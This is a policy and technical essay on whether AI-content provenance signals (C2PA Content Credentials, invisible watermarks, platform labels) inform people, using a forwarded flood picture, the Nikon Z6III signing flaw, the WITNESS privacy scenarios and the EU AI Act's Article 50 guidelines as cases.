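# Machine-checkable transparency signals and what people understand from them

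## Machine-checkable signals and the people they are meant to inform

Machine-checkable transparency signals are marks, records and documents about AI systems and their output. Software can verify their presence or form without human judgment. Companies that run image generators sign the files and hide patterns in the pixels. Social media platforms attach label fields to posts, and firms that build or use AI models publish documents about them and keep logs of what they do. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of four large platforms, lists the European Union, China and California among the jurisdictions that now legally require AI content to be marked.

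Software can confirm almost at once that a signal is in place, but it is harder to find out whether the affected person learned anything from it. Here, "affected person" means someone who sees AI-made content or is subject to an AI-assisted decision, not the auditors, platforms and regulators who also read signals.

### The signals

*Signed metadata* is information attached to a file and protected by a digital signature, which becomes invalid if anyone alters what it covers. It is mainly used to record provenance, meaning where content came from and how people edited it. The best-known open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A C2PA record is called a "manifest". Content Credentials is the public name for the data and for the small "cr" badge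 that some sites show. A program called a validator checks the signature and whether the file has changed since signing. The result is meant to inform both people and machines. IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), a guide from the news industry's technical standards body, compares the credentials to a nutrition label for audiences and recommends them to platforms as a signal "they can act on automatically".

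An *invisible watermark* is a pattern in the content itself, too faint for people to see or hear, that a detector can find. Usually, an encoder adds the pattern by changing the file slightly, and a decoder later extracts it, according to the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026). The pattern carries either some provenance data or an identifier for looking that data up. Only people with access to the decoder can check the watermark, and a company may keep the decoder for its own employees, license it to journalists and platforms, or open it to everyone. A person looking at a picture learns nothing from its watermark until somebody with a decoder passes the result on.

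The legal terminology is easy to misread. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 bills and laws and six other policy documents from the US and EU, and found that lawmakers sometimes use "watermark" only for hidden patterns and sometimes also for visible stamps and metadata. Lawmakers also count a mark as a "disclosure" even when detecting it requires a secret key. California's law calls a disclosure "manifest" if people can easily perceive it and "latent" if it is present but hidden, so a C2PA manifest counts as latent because nobody can see it without software.

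A visible *AI label* is a notice telling people that AI made or altered the content they are viewing. The person who uploads a post can add one, or the platform's software can, sometimes after reading signed metadata. Labels are meant for people, but software can check them too. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected them from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by reading post metadata and page code. An auditor can count labels this way without knowing whether any viewers looked at them.

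A *model card* is a document describing a model's intended uses, tests and limits. Software can confirm that the card exists and that its required fields are filled in, but a person has to judge whether the text is clear and the tests are relevant. The likely readers are developers and organisations choosing a model, and compliance staff who ask for the card before a purchase. People the model later scores or ranks may never see the card, and they benefit from it only if one of those readers understands it and acts on it.

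An *audit log* is a time-stamped record of what a system or its operators did. Software can check whether the entries are complete and in order and, if the log is cryptographically protected, whether anyone changed them afterwards. Auditors and investigators read logs to reconstruct events. Perhaps only a few lines matter to a person contesting a decision, who needs somebody to find and explain them.

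### The gap and its neighbours

There is a gap between checking and informing when a signal is present and passes its check, but the affected person is no better informed than they would have been without it. Software can check whether the signal is present and passes, but finding out whether it informs people requires evidence that compares people with and without it.

In August 2026, a Facebook user posted "before" and "after" pictures of a town in a valley, with a message about the suffering caused by floods in Nepal. An Instagram post from the same day placed the scene in Trishuli Bazaar, which a flash flood had just struck. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) established that AI had made both pictures. The fact-checkers ran the joined image and then each half through OpenAI's public Verify tool, which found SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind, all three times.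 The signal was correct and had survived being posted on Facebook, but it still took a fact-checker with a detector to turn it into information an ordinary reader could use.

Forgery is a different failure because it makes the signal false. Young and colleagues describe attacks in which someone adds or alters a manifest or watermark so that a genuine photograph appears synthetic, or a synthetic one genuine. Signals can also be false without forgery. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's AI detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said otherwise. Google then updated the tool. Better security and better detectors are the remedy for these errors, but they don't help a reader who never sees an accurate signal.

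Non-compliance means that a signal is missing where a rule requires it. Signals are usually missing on news sites. IPTC's running count, *C2PA content credentials*, found a manifest in 15 of 6,845 sampled images in July 2026, or 0.22 percent. Few of these absences are necessarily breaches, since signing is mostly voluntary for publishers. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) sensibly concludes that missing credentials leave a file's origin unresolved. IPTC hopes that absence will one day be a warning, but a reader who treated it as one now would distrust nearly every news photograph.

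Secrecy means that somebody withholds the facts. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that X applies AI labels automatically but names no method for detecting AI content, and that YouTube mentions an internal detection system without describing it. Improving how labels look would not tell an outsider how those systems work. In the gap itself, the facts are already in the file or on the record, but people still don't learn them.

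When a platform strips the manifest from an uploaded picture, the copy has no signal, even though the company that made the picture signed it and its own checks passed. This common case is borderline, but it belongs to the gap rather than to absence, because the signal existed and was removed before the picture reached the reader.

### One picture, eight questions

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a photorealistic picture of a flooded high street. The generator attaches a correct C2PA manifest recording that AI made the picture, signed with the company's certificate. A friend forwards the picture to a group chat with the words "look at the state of the town". Everyone who had a duty to mark the picture has done so, but whether anyone in the chat is better informed depends on several further questions.

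| Question | What a "yes" means for the flood picture |
|---|---|
| Is the signal valid? | The signature is intact and the picture is unchanged since signing |
| Does it survive copying? | The copy in the chat still has the manifest, or a watermark leading back to it |
| Does an app display it? | The chat app offers a notice or menu entry |
| Does the person notice it? | A member of the chat sees and reads the entry |
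| Does the person understand it? | The reader can say what the record establishes and what it leaves open |
| Does it change belief? | The reader becomes more or less sure about the picture or the flood |
| Does it make belief more accurate? | The new belief is closer to the truth |
| Does it help the person act? | The reader makes a better choice about forwarding, checking or travelling |

The later rows follow an older line of research on warnings. Conzola and Wogalter (2001), in *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, traced a warning from its source through a channel to a receiver, who must pay attention, comprehend it, form beliefs and attitudes, feel motivated and finally comply. The process can stop at any stage. According to a post at Communications of the ACM, Serge Egelman applied the model to computer security warnings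 in his doctoral dissertation. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* offered security designers a systematic way to look for the causes of human failure. Provenance signals need extra questions at the start, because machines can lose the message before any human receives it. They also need a separate question about accuracy because, unlike a worker who is safer for heeding a sound warning about a saw, a reader who heeds an AI label can still end up believing something false about the flood.

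The flood picture passes the first question by design, but passing shows less than many people would assume. Verification can show that nobody changed the signed statement. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* points out that verification cannot show that the scene is true or recover events that no one recorded.

The manifest is also lost if the friend sends a screenshot. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths among the things that strip credentials. A watermark is more likely to survive, as the Nepal pictures showed. A platform can also display a signal without preserving it. According to IPTC, LinkedIn shows the "cr" badge on signed images but removes the metadata from the version it serves, so a reader can see the badge and still be unable to run the displayed image through a validator.

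If the manifest survives, the app still has to show it to the user, and the same guide notes that sites do not show credentials by default. Messaging apps have only begun to do so. *WhatsApp is rolling out AI content label for channels on Android* (WABetaInfo, 2026) describes a label that channel administrators can use to tell followers that media was made with AI. The label does not cover pictures sent by a friend or in a private group. Google Messages is closer to the example. Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, explains that since September 2026 an Android user can press and hold a picture, tap "Info" and scroll down to a section headed "How this was made". The web version has no such section.

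People rarely take those three steps unless they notice something wrong with a picture, so the record mostly reaches those who were already suspicious. Chat members fooled by the picture are the least likely to open it. Google Photos similarly puts the record behind two menus. On Instagram and YouTube, Rijsbosch and colleagues found some categories of AI label only in the post description, one or two clicks away.

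A member who finds the entry may still misread it. Comprehension here means being able to say correctly what a signal does and does not establish. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) separates provenance, the history of a file, from authenticity, which includes whether the content truthfully represents events. The two are easy to confuse, and Google warns on its Google Photos help page that credentials do not reveal whether a photo is real or fake. One reader in the chat might take a signed record as an endorsement, while another might take "AI" to mean that the town is dry.

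The reader's belief may then stay the same, because they trust the friend more than a line in a menu, or it may change in the wrong direction. Suppose the high street really did flood and the picture only illustrates it. A reader who learns that AI made the picture may conclude that there was no flood, in which case a true signal has made their belief less accurate. Nepal had a real flood and AI-made pictures of it in the same week. Driver, in *AI image attempts to cast doubt on Gaza flooding hardship*, reported a more hostile variant in November 2026. After heavy rain flooded thousands of tents, social media users shared an AI-made image of a film crew around a flooded tent as proof that journalists were staging Palestinian suffering. A drop in belief is therefore a poor measure of success. The better measure is discernment, which is how much more often a person believes true items than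 false ones, and a label that makes people doubt everything equally does not raise it.

The last step is acting on the record. A chat member who reads it in time may decide not to forward the picture, which is the use Sood has in mind. But the record doesn't help a member who wants to know whether the road to work is open, however well they understand it.

### Different audiences for the same signal

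The signals in the flood picture could fail to inform people in the group chat and still satisfy everyone else with an interest in it, such as a regulator checking whether a company met its duties. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its name, must mark output so that machines can detect it. The deployer, which uses the system professionally, must visibly disclose deepfakes. The friend in the chat is acting privately and so is neither. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) explains that the EU's Code of Practice follows the same division, separating marking and detection from user-facing labels. According to *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026), a provider has to prove at an audit that its marks are persistent, robust and open to independent verification. It could do so without asking any readers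 what the marks mean.

A platform wants signals that its own software can read. TikTok, for example, reads C2PA metadata on upload and labels the video accordingly, which works even if people can't read the metadata.

Researchers, fact-checkers and forensic investigators have time, tools and a reason to look, so they can use signals that would mislead a casual viewer. Young and colleagues therefore recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, while investigators also get access to weaker ones. This would deliberately withhold some valid information from the public, but it may leave people better informed than showing everything would.

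Readers vary more than any of these professional groups. The same line of text has to work for a picture editor and for someone with no relevant expertise. In *Transparency as Architecture*, Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) found no guidance on adapting the AI Act's disclosures to people with different levels of expertise.

The person affected by a decision needs different information again. If an insurer uses an AI system to reject a claim from a householder on the flooded street, a complete model card and an intact log may satisfy the insurer's auditor. But the householder needs to know which fact counted against the claim, whether that fact is right, and how to contest it.

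## What a valid credential or watermark proves

A validator reports the signed picture of the flooded high street as valid only after the picture passes several checks, each of which proves something narrower than the word "valid" suggests.

### How Content Credentials work

A manifest begins with *assertions*, which are statements about the file, such as the camera model, the location or a thumbnail of the picture. C2PA (2025) counts 20 standard kinds, and software makers can add their own. Two kinds are compulsory: one lists actions such as "created", "edited" or "published", and can identify steps that an AI system performed, while the other ties the manifest to the file. Software writes some assertions and people type others. C2PA's technical specification leaves it to the reader to decide whether any assertion is true.

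The manifest must be tied to the file by a *hard binding*, which uses a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single pixel gives a different one, and finding another file with the same string is practically impossible. The signing software calculates this string for the picture, leaving out the part of the file that will hold the manifest, and stores it as an assertion.

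The software then lists the assertions in a *claim*, along with a hash of each one, and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. If H is the hash function, P the picture and a₁ to aₙ the assertions, the structure is:

- a₁ contains H(P)
- the claim C contains H(a₁), …, H(aₙ)
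- the signature is S = Sign(private key, C)

One signature therefore protects everything. Changing the picture breaks the match with a₁, and changing any assertion breaks the match with the claim.

The validator must also establish whose key it is. A *certificate* links a public key to a named holder, and a certificate authority vouches for the link. Other authorities may vouch for that authority. The validator follows this chain until it reaches an authority on its *trust list*. C2PA maintains such a list of authorities that meet its certificate policy. Web browsers check the identity of websites in much the same way.

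The named certificate holder is usually a product, such as a company's image generator, rather than a person. In a presentation for IPTC, Quinn (2025) explained that C2PA removed individual and organisational identity from the core standard in version 2.0, released in January 2024. According to IPTC, only hardware and software tools can now sign manifests. A publisher that wants its name on a picture adds a separate identity assertion, signed with a second certificate.

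Certificates expire, and an authority can revoke one early if something goes wrong. A timestamp from an outside service can show that the signature dates from before the expiry, so an old picture can stay valid. The validator can also ask the authority online whether it has revoked the certificate. The possible results are:

| Result | What the validator found |
|---|---|
| Well-formed | The manifest follows the standard's rules |
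| Valid | The manifest is also unchanged since signing, the signature dates from the certificate's lifetime, and no check has reported a revocation |
| Trusted | The certificate also leads back to an authority on the validator's list |
| Invalid | A check failed, for example because the picture no longer matches its hash |
| Not present | The file has no manifest that the validator can find |

"Trusted" describes the signer's certificate. It is not a verdict on the picture.

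When someone opens a signed photograph in compatible software to edit it, the software checks the old manifest and records the result in the new one. According to C2PA's guide for general readers, later validators cannot fully repeat that check because the file does not usually contain the earlier version of the picture, so they have to rely on the editing software having done it properly. If someone crops the photograph in a program that ignores C2PA, the next compatible program signs the cropped version. Its signature implicitly covers the crop even though no entry describes it, so an intact history can still omit edits.

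### How software finds a watermark

A hash check fails after even the smallest change, but a watermark is meant to survive some changes. Its detector therefore tests whether the pattern is too strong to be a coincidence, rather than requiring an exact match.

OpenAI's help page on provenance signals describes how its system, textGrain, marks text. A language model writes by repeatedly picking a token (a word or part of a word) according to a set of probabilities. textGrain creates several adjusted sets of those probabilities, each favouring different tokens, that average out to the original. A secret key selects which set the model uses at each step. A detector with the same key then tests whether the text follows the secret pattern more often than chance would predict.

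A simpler scheme shows why length matters. Suppose the key marks half of the equally likely options as favoured at each step. Ordinary text will land on a favoured option about half the time. If it does so k times in n choices, the detector can calculate

z = (k − n/2) / (√n / 2)

which is the distance from the chance result, measured in standard deviations. Suppose watermarked text lands on favoured options 60 percent of the time. Over 200 choices that is 120 hits, and z is about 2.8. Ordinary text gets that far less than once in a hundred tries. Over 50 choices it is 30 hits, and z is only 1.4, which ordinary text reaches about one time in ten. The EU's Code of Practice doesn't require watermarks in outputs shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. It also exempts code snippets, where there are fewer plausible choices to work with.

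OpenAI tested textGrain by writing 500 English prompts and translating them into the other 23 official EU languages. When set to wrongly flag 1 percent of unmarked texts, the detector found the watermark in 69.0 percent of marked texts in Spanish, the language with the highest rate, but only 42.2 percent in Romanian. OpenAI raised the rates in the weaker languages by strengthening the watermark.

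The meaning of a positive result also depends on how common watermarked text is. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 Spanish texts are watermarked, the detector flags 69 of them and 9 unmarked texts, so nearly nine in ten flags are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 are watermarked, it flags about 7 of them and 10 unmarked texts, so most flags are wrong. Ordinary readers can't run this test, since OpenAI reserves the text detector for approved researchers and similar institutions.

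Image watermark detectors, like those for text, involve a trade-off between missed marks and false alarms. OpenAI expects SynthID to survive light edits and some screenshots, but heavy cropping or compression can make it undetectable.

C2PA calls a credential *durable* if software can use a watermark's identifier to retrieve a stored copy of a lost manifest. If there is no watermark, the software can search with a *fingerprint*, a set of features calculated from the picture. A fingerprint search returns near matches as well as exact ones, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result.

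### What a positive result establishes

A trusted manifest on the flood picture proves that software with the generator company's key signed a statement that AI made the picture, and that neither the statement nor the picture has changed since. This gives readers someone to hold responsible for the statement. But the manifest doesn't prove that the statement is true, a limit C2PA accepts. Readers need other reasons to believe it, such as the company's reputation and the lack of any reason for it to lie.

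The Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-founded group that promotes the C2PA standard, describes in its *Frequently-asked questions* what happens when someone photographs an AI-generated image with a C2PA camera. The camera signs the photograph without flagging the AI image, because it can't analyse what the picture shows. The record accurately shows that the camera took the photograph, but a viewer who assumes the scene was real will be wrong.

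No check covers the caption either. The friend in the group chat could have sent a genuine, signed photograph of a flood from five years ago with the same words, "look at the state of the town", and the validator would return the same reassuring result. A reader might notice the old date in the record, but the software can't detect that it conflicts with what the caption implies.

According to OpenAI, a detected watermark indicates that one of the company's tools probably processed the content, but "does not show whether, or to what extent" the tool generated or edited it. A photograph uploaded for a small retouch could get the same result as a fully generated street scene, so detection alone doesn't support the statement "AI made this." The watermark also doesn't identify who made the picture or why, or confirm that the content is accurate or in the right context.

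A credential check and a watermark check can produce different results for the same file. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, gives a sample result for an image with a trusted manifest naming OpenAI but no detectable SynthID watermark. The guide tells developers to read each result independently. In this example, the manifest is enough to attribute the image to OpenAI, and the failure to detect a watermark doesn't weaken that attribution.

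C2PA's vocabulary makes it harder to explain what a valid credential proves. In its specification, "authenticity" means only that software can verify that a set of facts about the content has not been tampered with. C2PA's guide for general readers describes a badge indicating that a file and its provenance are "authentic and intact". This is correct under the technical definition, but easy to misread if readers assume the everyday meaning of "authentic".

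### What a missing signal establishes

A missing signal establishes almost nothing about where a picture came from. According to OpenAI, its checker may find no signal in the company's own output because the content predates the signals, came from an unsupported product, or lost its metadata and watermark before reaching the reader. The checker looks only for OpenAI's signals, so it will normally find nothing in another company's AI image either.

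In IPTC's July 2026 count, about 99.78 percent of the sampled news images had no manifest. If all the sampled images were genuine and fabricated images never have a manifest, finding no manifest would multiply the odds that a news image is fabricated by 1/0.9978, or about 1.002. A reader who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance of fabrication would move to about 50.05 percent.

A missing credential or watermark is informative only when the file would almost certainly have had one. If a company marked everything it made and someone had the original export, failing to find a mark would be good evidence that the file did not come from that company, though it wouldn't show that a human made it. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, but its reasoning is closer to "no". Credentials are optional, and C2PA writes that people should assume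 nothing about a file's trustworthiness purely from whether it has them.

A failed check differs from a missing signal, but both are weak evidence of deceit. An invalid manifest can show that the file no longer matches its record, and resizing a picture for a phone screen is enough to cause the mismatch. IPTC notes that the tools cannot tell malicious changes from innocent ones.

### The Nikon Z6III

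In August 2025 Nikon released firmware that added support for the Nikon Authenticity Service to its Z6III camera. The service is a C2PA feature intended mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness. By early September Horshack, a contributor to the website Nikon Rumors, had found a serious flaw. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) explained that the camera could combine several raw images, including one from a camera without C2PA enabled, and sign the result, which then passed authentication checks. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) later described a signed file that was an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image.

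The cryptography worked. A real Nikon camera signed the file with a real key, and the file had not changed afterwards. But the record implied the wrong origin, which neither a hash nor a signature tests. The flaw was also more serious than the known problem of photographing a screen, because a photograph of a screen may show glare or visible pixels, while an exact digital copy has none of these clues.

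Nikon suspended the service. In a notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025), the company confirmed "an issue" and promised an update once it had fixed it. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* then reported that Nikon would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued. That decision also affected photographers who had used the feature honestly.

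PetaPixel found that the suspension stopped only new users from installing certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing images until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which removed the certificate, so anyone who wanted to keep making fakes could stay offline. Online validators also kept accepting images from cameras with revoked certificates. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, the validators could have checked for revocation but did not do so by default, and Nikon could not change that itself.

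C2PA's specification lets validators skip the online revocation check. It classes a skipped check as information, not as a failure, so a manifest can count as valid even when nobody has checked whether its certificate has been revoked. A cautious reader who ran one of the fakes through a validator that skips the check could have trusted it more afterwards.

Nikon described the feature as a beta, and a flaw in one camera does not mean that other signed photographs are false. C2PA's conformance programme, which opened to the public in 2025, is meant to prevent this kind of failure. Manufacturers must provide evidence that their products protect the content, the assertions and the signing key, and the certificate records the security level each product reached. These requirements should make false records rarer, but a reader still has to trust that the device worked as intended, because the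 signature alone cannot confirm that.

### The filmmaker who did not know her name was there

The Nikon flaw put false information into valid records. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, is concerned that records can also contain accurate information about people without their knowledge. The group's report *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, launched in July 2026, examines this danger through seven scenarios. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes at length from one of them, which is fictional.

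A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA software because her distributors require it. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed it, and by default the software attaches these account details to every file she exports, using the optional identity extension. The switch to turn this off is in an advanced settings panel that she has never opened, and it is worded for people who know the C2PA specifications. She films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition, then sends the clip to a press freedom organisation abroad. She means to send it anonymously, but the file contains her name.

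A validator could find nothing wrong with this file. Software and anyone who opens the record can read her name, and she is the only person involved who doesn't know it is there. In this scenario the name is in the signed metadata, although Techdirt blames watermarks in its headline. OpenAI says its own provenance signals include no details about the user, organisation or prompt.

A scenario can show that a disclosure is possible but not how often it happens. Part of this scenario already matches how real software works. The Content Authenticity Initiative notes that when someone exports an image from Photoshop with Content Credentials (Beta) enabled, Adobe's inspection tool displays the name on their Adobe account. This does not show whether users realise their name is displayed.

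C2PA's main reply is that its core standard doesn't require anyone to be identified. Names are handled by optional extensions, and the specification strongly encourages software makers to let creators control what goes into the record. C2PA also allows *redaction*, which means a later editor can remove an assertion while the rest of the record stays verifiable. C2PA gives the example of a human rights defender who films police violence and sends the footage to an organisation, which removes the defender's details before using it as evidence.

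This reply addresses the worry that people will be forced to identify themselves better than the worry that they will do so unknowingly. In the WITNESS scenario, the software company has chosen to turn on the optional identity extension, and the filmmaker never makes a choice. Redaction can't hide her name from the first recipient, because it is already in the file she sends, but it could protect her from later audiences if that recipient thinks to use it. The new claim must still list the removed assertion by its label, which shows what type of information was removed. Nobody may redact the list of actions or the hard binding.

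Independent reviewers and C2PA have raised similar concerns. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* found that real products could override the standard's privacy guidance, and cited C2PA's warning that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* lists the use of provenance data to amplify surveillance as a possible harm. WITNESS still supports provenance, which its representative Jacobo Castellanos called "a key tool for reclaiming trust", but wants safeguards in place while companies are still building the system.

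Leaving out the name may not keep a publisher anonymous. In another WITNESS scenario, an organisation publishes footage from a war zone anonymously, but the record shows which software signed it. The same software signature appears throughout the organisation's public archive, and few others in the region use that tool, so a hostile government can link the footage to the organisation.

Checking a record can expose people too. Depending on the software, a viewer's device may contact an outside server, which can log the viewer's internet address, the time and the file. The Nikon case showed why validators should check online whether an authority has revoked a certificate since the signing, but that request can also reveal who is looking at a sensitive picture.

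*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) explores technical methods that could solve some of these problems, ranging from pseudonyms to full anonymity. In one example, a photographer who documents human rights abuses wants to prove a connection to a news agency without revealing a name. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify the photographer either, because a government could then force it to do so. Such methods would help the filmmaker only if her software used them by default, since she doesn't know that she has anything to hide.

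## When the law counts a person as informed

When a friend forwards an AI-generated picture of a flood to a group chat, Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires the company behind the image generator to have marked the picture, but does not require the friend to label it. The article, which has applied since 2 August 2026, also requires that people be given clear information about AI content by the time they are first exposed to it. Nobody in the chat can see the company's mark, so whether the law counts them as informed depends on what "exposed" means.

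### Marking, labelling and timing

Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate or alter images, video, audio or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-made. Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty does not apply to standard editing, such as spellchecking or removing red-eye, to changes that do not substantially alter what the user supplied, or to police work that the law authorises.

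The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, treat marking and detection as parts of the same duty, so a provider that embeds a hidden mark but offers no way to detect it has not complied. The Commission also says that the marks should concern how content was made, not who made it, so providers should not process information about the creator for marking. That would keep a name like the filmmaker's out of the compulsory marks, but not out of the optional records that exposed her.

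Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The legal meaning of "deepfake" is wider than the everyday one. According to the European Commission, a realistic AI image of a place or event that could plausibly exist counts if it would falsely appear authentic to part of the foreseeable audience, even if it shows no real person and nobody meant to deceive. The flooded high street would qualify if a news site published it, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not. Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works also need a disclosure, but it can be discreet enough not to spoil the work.

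The deployer's label must be visible or audible without special tools or steps. Text doesn't need a label if a person has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The review must at least include checking the facts, and if AI substantively rewrites the text after approval, it needs a label. For example, a storm warning that a weather institute's AI posts on social media without review needs a label, but an AI-written safety warning doesn't if a public official approves it before it goes out and the agency takes responsibility for it. The agency doesn't have to tell readers that AI wrote the approved warning, because someone is accountable for its content.

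Article 50(5) sets out how and when people must receive "the information referred to in paragraphs 1 to 4", which also includes notices about chatbots and about systems that read emotions or sort people by their biometric data. The people concerned must receive it "in a clear and distinguishable manner", no later than their first interaction or exposure, and in a form that meets the accessibility rules.

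### The case against relying on an invisible mark

Together, these provisions support a simple argument that a hidden mark cannot be enough:

1. Everyone likely to be exposed to AI content is meant to benefit from the marking duty.
2. The information that Article 50(2) provides for must reach those people clearly, no later than their first exposure.
3. An invisible mark tells a person nothing at that moment.

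It follows that a provider relying only on an invisible mark breaks the law, even if the mark is perfect.

The European Commission accepts the first premise. The beneficiaries it lists in point 55 of its guidelines include all people likely to be exposed, alongside authorities, researchers, journalists, platforms and others. The second premise comes from the text of the Act, and in point 141 the Commission confirms that the people concerned include anyone exposed to content covered by Article 50(2), whether or not they used the AI system. The third is hard to dispute, since designers of invisible marks try to make them imperceptible.

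The weakest point in the argument is the word "information" in the second premise. The other paragraphs each require a company to inform people or disclose something, so it is clear what must be provided on time. Article 50(2) requires only that output be marked and detectable. The "information" there could be the fact that AI made the content, in which case the argument succeeds, or the result a detector gives, in which case there is nothing to provide until somebody runs the detector. In March 2026, before the guidelines came out, Schmitt and colleagues took the stricter view that Article 50(2) itself requires labels in both human-understandable and machine-readable form.

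### The Commission's answer

In point 77, the European Commission says that the information is "notably the result of the detection", and that first exposure is "the moment at which natural persons are willing to verify the origin" of some content and open a detector. Scrolling past the flood picture is therefore not a first exposure under Article 50(2). A member of the chat has a first exposure only after becoming suspicious, finding the right detector and uploading the picture.

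The structure of Article 50 gives this reading some support. If every provider had to make its marks visible, almost all AI content would already have a label, and there would be little reason for a separate rule requiring deployers to label deepfakes and some public-interest text. The exception for reviewed text would also stop working, because even if a newspaper checked an AI-written summary and took responsibility for it, the provider's visible mark would still be there. Lawmakers seem unlikely to have negotiated these limits on visible labels only to cancel them in the next paragraph.

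The wording suggests the opposite. Lawmakers could have limited the timing rule to paragraphs 1, 3 and 4, but they included paragraph 2. Other parts of the guidelines are also hard to reconcile with point 77.

Point 38 lists techniques that cannot, on their own, tell people that they are talking to a chatbot. One is a machine-readable mark "not perceivable by users at the point of interaction". The European Commission adds that such marks remain appropriate for Article 50(2), but it accepts as fact that a hidden mark does not inform the people who encounter it. It does so again in point 117, where it bars deployers from relying on the provider's mark because such marks are "not immediately clear and distinguishable" for people exposed to a deepfake. That wording comes from Article 50(5), which also covers providers.

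Point 142 is harder to reconcile. Information is not clear and distinguishable if people can easily miss it under normal conditions, for instance because it is "hidden under layers of menu options". By that standard, the entry in Google Messages that takes three steps to reach would probably fail as a disclosure. A checker on a different website is even easier to miss, since nothing in the picture leads to it. The Commission could reply that point 142 applies to the page showing the detector's result, where a plain sentence such as "this image was made with AI" would pass. That reading is consistent with point 77, but it treats people who have already sought out a detector as the normal case.

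Point 77 conflicts most clearly with point 143, where the Commission says that the duty to inform, for content under both Article 50(2) and Article 50(4), applies to every output and every person exposed to it. It describes exposure as any moment when a person is "reasonably likely to be exposed to the output" and to perceive the disclosure. On a natural reading, that moment comes when the picture appears in the chat. A defender of point 77 might argue that, with a hidden mark, there is no disclosure to perceive until a detector returns a result, but that reading would let a provider postpone its own deadline by making its marks harder to notice.

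Point 77 also gives the phrase "at the latest" almost no effect. A deadline normally protects people who would otherwise be informed too late or not at all. If the deadline is set by when a person decides to check, there is no deadline for people who never check, and the provider cannot miss it.

The Commission's outcome is easier to defend than the definition of exposure it used to get there. Under that definition, a person who saw a picture a week before checking it can count as informed on time. The Commission could instead have said that Article 50(2) does not require visible labels, and that Article 50(5) controls how clearly a detector presents its results. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

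### Critics and replies

While the guidelines were still a draft, Mikita Piatrou raised the timing problem in *Transparency obligations for machines or people*, a sponsored article that also appeared on the intellectual property site IP Stars. Piatrou asked readers how often they check content in a detection tool. The May 2026 draft treated detection tools as sufficient without explaining how they met the first-exposure deadline. Point 77 of the July guidelines explains this, but the explanation depends on people habitually checking content in a detection tool, which Piatrou doubted they do.

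Piatrou instead proposed using the machine-readable mark for technical and provenance details that would be too long or intrusive to display, and Article 50(5) to guarantee that people could perceive that content came from AI when it mattered. This would give the chat members what they need, but it would also bring back the difficulty about reviewed text unless the guarantee had exceptions that Article 50(5) does not contain.

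Brittney Ball, who writes about software documentation, calls this problem "Machine-Only Transparency" in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (2026), meaning a disclosure that a detector can read but the content's audience cannot. Ball compares it with automatic checks on software manuals. At a former employer, a green tick confirmed that a page was well-formed and its links worked, but did not show whether a developer could finish the task. Ball takes the point about timing from the analysis of the May draft, so it does not answer point 77 directly. The main objection still holds, because a detector cannot inform someone who does not know to run it.

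Ball's remedy is to explain plainly, beside the "generate" button, which outputs are marked and who can check them. This would be easy to add and would teach more people that checkers exist, but it would reach the friend who makes or sends the picture sooner than the people who receive it.

One reply to these critics is that dangerous content, such as a deepfake that a company or public body publishes, needs a visible label anyway under Article 50(4). But the duty does not apply to people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. The European Commission gives the example of someone who makes deepfakes privately and spreads them on social media. The exemption also covers the friend in the group chat, but it ends if the person regularly earns money from the activity or otherwise acts in a trade or profession, as an influencer with sponsors does.

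The provider must mark AI-generated content even when the user is exempt from labelling it. The Commission gives the example of a family Christmas card with deepfakes on it. The family need not label them, but the company whose system made them must still mark them. When people share pictures privately, the invisible mark is therefore often the only one the law requires. The reply that appeals to visible labels fails here, where an ordinary person is most likely to receive a picture from someone they trust.

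The AI Act leaves a similar gap for platforms, because a service that only hosts or passes on other people's AI content is not a deployer under the Act. The Commission "strongly" encourages such services to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, though the largest platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act.

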